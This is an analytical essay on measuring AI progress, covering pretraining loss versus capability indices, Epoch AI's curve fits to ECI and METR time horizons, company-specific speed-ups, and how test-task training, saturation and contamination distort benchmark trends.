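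Even a perfect estimate would describe only how developers have trained models so far. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. Developers have had little reason to train models this way. According to oaoage, Kaplan similarly points out that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.

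### Loss sped up but the capability index did not

A second puzzle is that the loss of OpenAI's released models began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted one straight line to the losses before that change and another to the losses after it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The ratio depends on how you fit the trend, and METR's range is four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report by Techkoll.

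Loss fell unevenly during the slow period. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, and GPT-4, which dates from March 2023. The two are at most about 15 months apart, so loss fell by at least 0.06 a year, almost three times the average that METR found for the whole period. Apart from GPT-4.5, it then changed little until 2026. Part of the sevenfold acceleration therefore comes from the comparison with this unusually flat stretch.

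gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for the flat stretch. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary research and then used computing power that it already had. The sharp fall would be a company catching up, and the rate might not last.

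Anthropic's curve fits this account fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. If a general breakthrough in pretraining had caused the acceleration, it might be equally clear at both companies. Different test data could also explain some of the contrast.

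Whatever the cause, if loss mainly drove capability, capability gains should have sped up too. GPT-4.5 is 8.8 points above GPT-4o on the public ECI, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 49 points a year. At the lower rate suggested by the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it would still add about 26. In Epoch AI's data, the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. METR sees no break in early 2026 in either ECI or its own capability index.

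Techkoll summarises an explanation that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed on December 5. Models differ both in the strength of their base models and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. Both indices let models use as many tokens as they need, within limits, so they reflect both kinds of progress.

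A steady index could then conceal a change in what drives it. These yearly gains are invented:

| Period | From pretraining | From better use of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2026 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Pretraining contributes five times as much in 2026, but the index rises at the same rate. This explanation has the drawback of requiring progress in using tokens to slow down just as pretraining speeds up. That could be a coincidence, or OpenAI could have moved staff and computing power from token use to pretraining. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its reports.

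Researchers could test this by giving every model the same small token budget, or no tokens for reasoning. If METR's researchers are right, scores under those conditions should have stayed fairly flat in 2025 and risen faster in 2026. The AISI experiments with different token budgets show that such comparisons are practical and that results may differ between abilities.

There are also less interesting explanations. A given fall in loss may improve capability less at 0.8 than at 0.9. Or OpenAI may have added more code to its training data, in which case its loss on code would overstate how much its base models improved.

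Lower loss has also sometimes come with higher capability. Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's capability index. Pachocki would expect this, but one model isn't enough to determine how much of the gain came from pretraining.

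### Frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP

On the same day as Kaplan's article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper with Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish clarified that the figure includes RL and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

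"Most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guesses that the models below the line include several versions of Claude Opus.

Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and it has an ECI of 129.0. Epoch AI lists seven Claude models from the first seven months of 2026, and the weakest, Sonnet 4.6, has an ECI of 152.2. Some of the seven were very probably trained on less than 10^26 FLOP, which is at most 2.6 times Llama's compute, and they scored at least 23 points higher. Ho and colleagues estimate that tenfold more compute adds about nine points, so the extra compute would explain fewer than four of those 23 points.

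McCandlish concludes that compute is a worse guide to frontier progress than people assume, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. This supports Pachocki's preference for loss over compute, at least for pretraining, since a more efficient algorithm lowers loss without adding FLOP. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes makes the same argument. But Llama-3.1-405B was not a reasoning model, so part of the 23-point gap comes from RL and longer reasoning, which loss wouldn't measure either.

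Nobody outside the companies can yet work out how much of the recent drop in loss came from compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models were on the same line as the earlier ones, more compute would explain their lower loss, but if they were well below it, the explanation would be better data or algorithms.

McCandlish's disclosure covers the compute used in training runs for individual models, but not the compute used for experiments, which Epoch AI estimates is much larger. A company could therefore need a lot of compute to discover an algorithm that lets it train each model with little compute. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research, but expects that as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs don't get much bigger.

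## Dating the speed-up: which benchmarks accelerated and which did not

The leading models began to improve faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models came out. This allows a new test of the equal-rates claim, because a shared factor that starts to rise faster should speed up every measure that depends on it. Suppose each measure is a weighted copy of one factor, F:

measure = constant + weight · F

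If F's growth rises from 6 points a year to 14, a measure with a weight of 0.5 goes from gaining 3 points a year to 7, and a measure with a weight of 2 goes from 12 to 28. Both measures now grow about 2.3 times as fast as before.

You can therefore compare each measure with its own past and ignore its units. This avoids the problem with Epoch AI's domain indices, which by definition all gain 20 points between the same two models. The comparison still depends on each scale being roughly linear.

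### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes the most direct comparison of this kind. It covers four measures:

- **ECI:** the general index, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5.
- **Time horizon:** METR's measure for software tasks. Epoch AI used its logarithm, so a constant doubling time gives a straight line.
- **Maths index:** an ability score from individual questions in MATH, Mock AIME, FrontierMath and MathArena.
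- **WeirdML V2 index:** a similar score for unusual machine-learning problems. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools.

These measures overlap. Mock AIME, FrontierMath and WeirdML all feed into ECI, so faster progress in maths would speed up the general index too.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

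| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A jump and a new rate with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | A straight line, or one with a single break | At most one change of rate, at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
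| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p, which is above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | A rate that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. For ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicted scores over the next six months. It then added one observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until it ran out of data. It judged the curve with the lowest average error to be the best. Epoch AI also dropped observations to check whether that would change which curve came out best.

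Companies that release models more often can seem to progress faster even if they don't. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including using only record-breaking models and interpolating between them day by day. Its main conclusions held in all four.

### Three measures sped up

ECI, the time horizon and the maths index all accelerated. For each, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

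The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence that it follows two straight lines. On each measure, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. Epoch AI also chose where to split the data after it knew when reasoning models had arrived, and a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn the second line. The choice of curve matters a lot for forecasts, because two straight lines imply steady progress from here, while a hyperbola implies infinite capability on a particular date.

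Later data look more like steady progress. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. All 13 record-setting reasoning models were within about two points of a straight line. When the first of them came out, in September 2024, that line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning trend, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

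"Reasoning" here is shorthand for several changes developers made within a few months of each other: using more compute at answering time, doing more RL and training models to write out their reasoning. The trend lines can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Why WeirdML might be different

A single straight line predicted the WeirdML V2 index best. Progress on it could still have been fast, because a line can be steep from the start. But if one factor drove all four measures, WeirdML should have sped up along with the other three.

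Epoch AI points out that the three accelerating measures consist largely of maths and programming. Developers have targeted both, and both are easy to use for RL because a computer can check the answers. This can't fully explain why WeirdML didn't accelerate, because a computer can check its answers too, by measuring the accuracy of the model's predictions.

The explanation works better if it is narrowed to say that models may have improved most in settings that resemble their training. Recent RL has not focused on writing code in five attempts without tools, which is the format WeirdML uses. AISI's token-budget experiments make the narrower version plausible, because a tight limit hid part of newer models' progress in cybersecurity. If WeirdML's limits are responsible, rerunning the same problems with tools and more attempts should show a speed-up.

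The third possibility is that WeirdML did speed up, but there are too few data to show it. Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Suppose record-breaking models are released at even intervals and their scores scatter by about two points around the true line. With five models over one year, the standard error of the slope is 2.5 points a year. With ten models over two years, it is 1.0. With only the five models, a true rate of 6 points a year could easily be estimated as anything from 1 to 11. A change to 14 would usually stand out, but a smaller change, such as to 10, could easily go unnoticed. When data are limited, simple curves also tend to forecast better than more flexible ones, which fit the noise.

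WeirdML is only weak evidence of a separate trend, because a modest speed-up is hard to rule out and the benchmark's limits on attempts and tools could have hidden a larger one.

### When the break came

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, put the break in ECI in April 2024. The rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a factor of about 1.9 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The same method gave an acceleration by a factor of 1.4 in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. That is inside the interval for ECI, so the two figures are not evidence that software ability sped up less than general capability.

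The April date seems too early for reasoning models to have caused the break. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August. The early date is probably a result of the method, which required the two lines to meet. If progress jumped in September and then continued at a faster rate, lines that have to meet would cross before then. This effect can be large. When the reasoning line in Epoch AI's later update is extended backwards, it crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out.

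The size of the speed-up also depends on where the data start. The earlier analysis included models from before 2023 and found a rate of 8.3 points a year before the break. The update starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and finds a pre-break rate of about 6 points a year. Leaving out the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 makes the old rate look slower and the speed-up look bigger.

Estimates for the time horizon vary even more. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which shortens the doubling time from about 7.6 months to 3.6. METR (2026) found the same doubling time as before, 196 days, when it combined the new estimates with its old ones for early models. Both can be true, because the average since 2019 can stay the same while the recent trend gets steeper. METR also found that a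 straight line fitted slightly less well than before.

These recent estimates are based on few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models went from a horizon of about one hour to about four hours during 2025, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. The January update added longer tasks, but the uncertainty is still large. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

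*METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and RL starts at 1% of it. RL compute can grow 40-fold in a year if its share rises to 10%, and another 40-fold the next year if its share rises to 100%. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total. Growth from a rising share can't last long, so a speed-up that depends on it should fade. Up to June 2026, the ECI trend showed no sign of slowing. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was still fast in METR's evidence too, but that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

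### Different levels, often similar growth

Models can be far worse at one kind of task than another and still improve at the same rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) shows this by estimating time horizons for nine existing benchmarks and for Tesla's self-driving software.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
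| Competition maths, science questions and competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful estimate | – |

A 50-fold gap between the time horizons for computer use and software is about 5.6 doublings (2^5.6 ≈ 50). If both horizons double every four months, computer use stays about 22 months behind software, which matches METR's estimate of roughly two years. The two trends are then parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. One shared factor could produce both, with computer use being harder for models.

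Differences in growth rate compound over time. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months only doubles, so the ratio of the first to the second grows 16-fold. Self-driving is therefore the clearest case of separate progress in METR's data. But Tesla's software is not a general-purpose language model, and METR used an entirely different method to measure it, so this case has little bearing on whether abilities within one model improve at different rates.

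Even the range of 2 to 6 months is wide. Over a year, it is the difference between 64-fold and fourfold growth. Some of that probably comes from the method. Leaving out guessing, METR's formula is:

P(success) = logistic(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is how long the task takes people, and β measures how much harder a task gets for the model when the task's length doubles. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks of a fixed length rises from 50% to 88%, an increase of 2 in logits. The horizon has doubled 3.3 times if β is 0.6, but only 1.7 times if β is 1.2. The same rise in scores therefore gives a measured growth rate twice as high in the first case.

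Many public leaderboards give only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate β. In those cases, METR assumed 0.6, the average for its own tasks. Using 0.6 for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose β is much higher, made the horizon appear to grow faster than it did with the right value.

On video benchmarks, length hardly affects difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability.

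METR also warns that people may build benchmarks for tasks where they expect rapid progress. It had hardly any domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether models usually catch up in such domains or stay behind. Its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes similar exponential trends at very different levels. The tasks behind METR's main estimate are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

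### Separate breaks at OpenAI and Anthropic

A trend line for the whole industry follows the best model at each date, whichever company built it. The line can therefore get steeper even if no company speeds up. Suppose company A starts at 130 points and gains a steady 8 a year, while company B starts at 120 and gains a steady 14. A leads for the first 20 months. B then overtakes it, and the industry's rate rises from 8 to 14 points a year.

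In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist made a related argument about ECI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 break happened at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier, while Anthropic had no such break in 2024 but sped up in late 2025. On this account, each company's rate roughly doubled once, so the industry trend combines two separate events.

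The models on Epoch AI's frontier support the first part. OpenAI built four of the ten non-reasoning models that set records, but ten of the 13 reasoning models that did. The table below gives a rough rate for each company, calculated from Epoch AI's scores for the first and last model in each period.

| Company | First model | Last model | ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2 |
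| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 136.6 to 161.7 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 119.5 to 146.9 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22 |

OpenAI's rate of improvement clearly rose, and on these figures it much more than doubled, because the company's scores had barely changed since GPT-4. Anthropic's rate nearly doubled, but that result depends heavily on Fable 5. If the last period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, which came less than two weeks earlier, the rate is 16 points a year instead of 22.

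It is also unclear whether OpenAI sped up only once. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, its best score rose at 21 points a year, which looks like a second speed-up. But OpenAI had not beaten that score by mid-August. Including those months lowers the rate to 13 points a year, so periods this short are a poor basis for dating a speed-up.

### What sped Anthropic up

METR had much better access when it studied the same question. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

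Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

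When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR said Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Another possible explanation is that developers sped up at different times. OpenAI had already sped up by late 2024, so much of METR's baseline period came after OpenAI's break. Including OpenAI's models would then raise the baseline rate and make the later change look smaller.

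The shape of Anthropic's speed-up is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump with Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change of rate is harder to exclude. Anthropic can introduce a larger class of model only occasionally, so forecasts depend on how much of the speed-up came from the jump.

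The cause is disputed too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. But nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it benefited from large-scale RL for reasoning, a year after OpenAI did. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up.

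Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 ECI points above its predecessor. OpenAI gained almost the same amount, 7.6 points, from GPT-4o to o1-mini. Anthropic therefore seems to have had its jump from reasoning well before October 2025, so that jump doesn't neatly explain the later change. Large-scale RL could still explain it if Anthropic expanded RL gradually, and moving compute from pretraining to RL wouldn't require total compute to grow any faster.

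METR says that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which is compatible with both explanations. Outsiders can't check some of the evidence METR saw, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. If coding agents are the main cause, other companies that use them should speed up as well. OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall faster in February 2026, but its ECI scores are too noisy to show whether its overall progress also sped up.

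Whichever explanation is right, the breaks came at different times at different companies. That is hard to explain with an input that grew for the whole industry at once, such as the supply of better chips. The compute claim fits this timing better if it refers to how each company divides its compute, but then total training FLOP is not enough to make a forecast.

### Tasks that are hard to check

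Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) makes the same point about METR's assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If RL caused the speed-up, progress might not have accelerated on tasks such as giving strategic advice or writing a good essay. Epoch AI raised this possibility but did not test it.

A real split would show up as a difference in how much each kind of task sped up. These yearly gains are invented:

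| Task | Before reasoning models | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Hard to check, with a shared speed-up | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Hard to check, with a real split | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |

In both of the lower rows, models improve more slowly at the task that is hard to check, but only the last row is evidence of a split. A single comparison of today's scores, or even of today's rates of improvement, isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

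Researchers would need scores for the same models on several tasks of each kind, ideally going back to early 2023. The tasks would have to leave room for improvement throughout, and the tools, token budgets and graders would have to stay the same. If a newer, more generous AI model grades the later answers, progress will appear to speed up even if the answers haven't improved. The gap between the kinds of task should open at OpenAI in late 2024 and at other companies when they scaled up RL, a pattern that would be hard to attribute to anything other than RL.

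Neither Epoch AI's four measures nor METR's domain study provides such a comparison. WeirdML is not a substitute because its answers are easy to check. METR's computer-use benchmarks aren't either, because performance on them can be low and still improve quickly.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In AISI's experiments, extra tokens helped much more in cybersecurity than on medical questions, as expected if reasoning helps most where answers can be checked. But *Where and What to Reward?* suggests that developers can use RL for at least some open-ended tasks if a second model scores the answers, so even if there was a real split in 2024, it could have narrowed since.

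## False signs of separate trends: scale, saturation and training for the test

Benchmark scores can follow separate trends even when the underlying abilities don't. In 2024, newer open models seemed to score much higher than older ones for the same compute on some benchmarks but not on others. The difference disappeared when researchers gave every model the same preparation for the tests.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

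accuracy = guessing rate + k · max(0, log C − c) + d · N

C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and k is how fast they then rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so d is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, but close to zero on ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). A forecaster who took these leads at face value would have drawn separate trend lines, with fast progress in exam knowledge and maths and none in science or common sense.

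The researchers suspected that the newer models had simply been trained more on the kinds of task in MMLU and GSM8K, which they call "training on the test task". For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and Meta chose Llama 3's data mix partly by its effect on benchmark scores. This can happen without test questions leaking, and the researchers consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

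To give the models equal preparation, the researchers trained all 56 on the same examples before testing them: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, and some that had scored no better than guessing made double-digit gains.

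The format of the questions explains why only some benchmarks had shown a gap. MMLU lists the options and asks for a letter. The standard versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag instead check which full answer the model finds most probable. The researchers tried both formats, with these gaps between newer and older models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Choosing a letter | Comparing full answers | Choosing a letter, after identical training |
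|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 1 | Under 1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Only the gaps in the first column are statistically significant. Newer models were better at choosing answers by letter, so they scored higher than older models on whichever benchmark used that format. The researchers also created the gap on purpose by giving the extra training only to copies of older models. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

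The maths result is harder to interpret than the multiple-choice one, because training on 600,000 maths problems probably teaches a model some maths as well as the format of the test. The multiple-choice gaps closed after training on questions from other tests, which is better evidence that they came from differences in familiarity with the format.

Some differences in efficiency between model families may have the same cause. Before the extra training, every Pythia model scored near the guessing rate on both benchmarks, and Qwen1.5 looked clearly better than Pythia and Llama 2. Afterwards, the three families followed similar trends.

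The original gap was misleading about how much the models had learned from their compute, but people who used the models as released did get better answers to multiple-choice questions. If developers prepare models for some tasks and neglect others, the abilities they deliver will diverge, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, even if a little training would let every model catch up.

### What later studies found

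*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model separately for each benchmark on that benchmark's training questions. Before this training, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time on average, and afterwards about 88% of the time. (These figures are converted from the study's rank correlations, 0.52 before and 0.76 after.) Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

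The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. Models with more pretraining compute also tended to score higher on that component. Some of the smaller components that earlier researchers interpreted as separate skills may therefore reflect uneven preparation for the tests.

These models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a range that wide makes results on almost any two tests agree, as a wide range of release dates does. But it can't explain the rise from 70% to 86%, because the models were the same before and after. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger concern. Most were multiple-choice, none involved long agentic tasks, and the researchers excluded six for problems such as training that failed to help more than a fifth of the models. Abilities that are hard to improve with a little training were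 therefore less likely to be in the sample.

Choosing the "same preparation" is also difficult. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model is trained with reinforcement learning on that question, then on the benchmark's own questions, where it is rewarded for giving its most frequent answer. This raised the rank correlation between two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91, which suggests that the lower correlation mostly reflected their different formats rather than two separate maths abilities.

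Wang and Heckel also applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. Those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points, but the method almost eliminated the lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress was familiarity with the task. But the method gave the base model RL on maths problems, which is also how some of the versions were made, so the base model was not a proper control. It would have caught up even if RL improves reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model, kept its lead, so the method doesn't erase every difference.

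### One ability, two tests

Scores can also diverge when nobody has trained for the test. Suppose a single ability rises by 1 unit a year. Test A has difficulty 0 and test B has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 1 in the logistic formula used in item response theory.

| Ability | Score on A | Gain on A | Score on B | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 5% | – |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 12% | 7 |
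| 2 | 88% | 15 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 73% | 23 |

A gains three times as much as B in the first year, but B gains eight times as much as A in the fourth. On a chart, one ability seems to stall just as another speeds up, although both tests measure the same thing. When converted to logits, A's score goes from 0 to 4 and B's from −3 to 1, so each gains exactly 1 a year.

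MMLU's history looks a lot like test A's. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of academic knowledge released in early 2025, is still in the range where scores rise quickly. Its best score rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% by April 2026. These results don't show that models stopped gaining general knowledge and started gaining expert knowledge.

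METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so saturation makes the estimate more uncertain instead. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, few remain that could show where its limit is. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. One task could therefore create an apparent divergence between software and another ability.

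### Where logits fail

Logits give the right answer in the example because the tests have equal slopes and scores can go all the way from 0% to 100%. Real tests often need a longer formula:

score = g + (m − g) · logistic(a(θ − b))

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is the slope. The score expected from guessing is g, and the highest score a model can legitimately reach is m.

If test A had a slope of 2 and test B a slope of 1, a rise of 1 a year in a single shared ability would raise A's logit by 2 a year and B's by 1. Researchers can estimate slopes, but if they use the same data to estimate rates of progress, the differences in progress they are looking for show up as differences in slope instead, as they do in Epoch AI's domain indices.

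Guessing hides early progress. Suppose B were a multiple-choice test with four options per question. As ability rose from 0 to 1, the score would rise from 29% to 34%, and the logit of the score would rise by only 0.25. A researcher who forgot to subtract the guessing rate would conclude that ability was improving at a quarter of its real speed.

Faulty questions hide progress when scores are near the maximum. Lee notes that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, which puts the practical maximum near 93%. The ordinary logit rises by 0.16 from GPT-4o's score of 88.7% to GPT-4.1's 90.2%. Dividing both scores first by a maximum of 93.5% increases that gain to 0.39, and using a maximum of 92% increases it to 0.62. Lowering the assumed maximum by 1.5 points raises the estimated gain by more than half, so it is better to use a harder test than to refine the correction when scores are this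 high.

### Does "faster" have a meaning?

A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit, so no correction can reveal its true rate of improvement. Take the two tests again, but measure ability as φ = e^θ instead of θ. The formulas become:

score on A = φ / (φ + 1)

score on B = φ / (φ + 20)

Every predicted score stays the same, but ability now goes from 1 to 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, so steady progress has become exponential growth. Scores alone can't show which scale is right. People use the first scale because it makes the formula simple, which is a reasonable convention.

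The objection is sound, but it rules out fewer comparisons than it might seem to. It doesn't affect a comparison that would stay true if someone stretched the scale smoothly without changing the order of the models.

| Statement | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Model X is better than model Y at coding but worse at maths | Yes |
| Models passed a particular person's level in 2025 | Yes |
| An ability has stopped improving | Yes, if the test still had room for improvement |
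| Progress changed pace abruptly in September | Yes |
| Progress was twice as fast in 2026 as in 2024 | No |
| Maths is improving twice as fast as writing | No |

The most useful evidence of separate abilities is a reliable reversal, where one model beats another on one test and loses to it on a second. If a single factor determined every score, and a higher factor always meant a higher score, all tests would rank the models in the same order, apart from noise. A reliable reversal therefore rules out such a factor, however the scores are scaled.

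Stretching the scale does not remove an abrupt change of pace. It multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same number, so the date of the break and the ratio of the two rates stay the same. Stretching therefore leaves part of the evidence on the 2024 speed-up intact, but it can change comparisons of average rates over a year or two on either side of the break.

Taken literally, the claim that abilities grow at equal rates needs a unit. METR's time horizon measures tasks by the time people need for them, so it makes sense to say that horizons for two kinds of work double equally often. But equal doubling times for task length don't show that the underlying abilities are growing equally fast.

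### Leaked questions and their paraphrases

If test questions end up in the training data, scores on that test can rise while scores on similar tests stay flat. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for test questions in the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the model's reinforcement learning datasets. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

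Reworded questions were much more common. The researchers searched for training examples that were worded differently from a test question but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Standard filters, which mostly look for matching text, together removed only 11% of these examples for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP.

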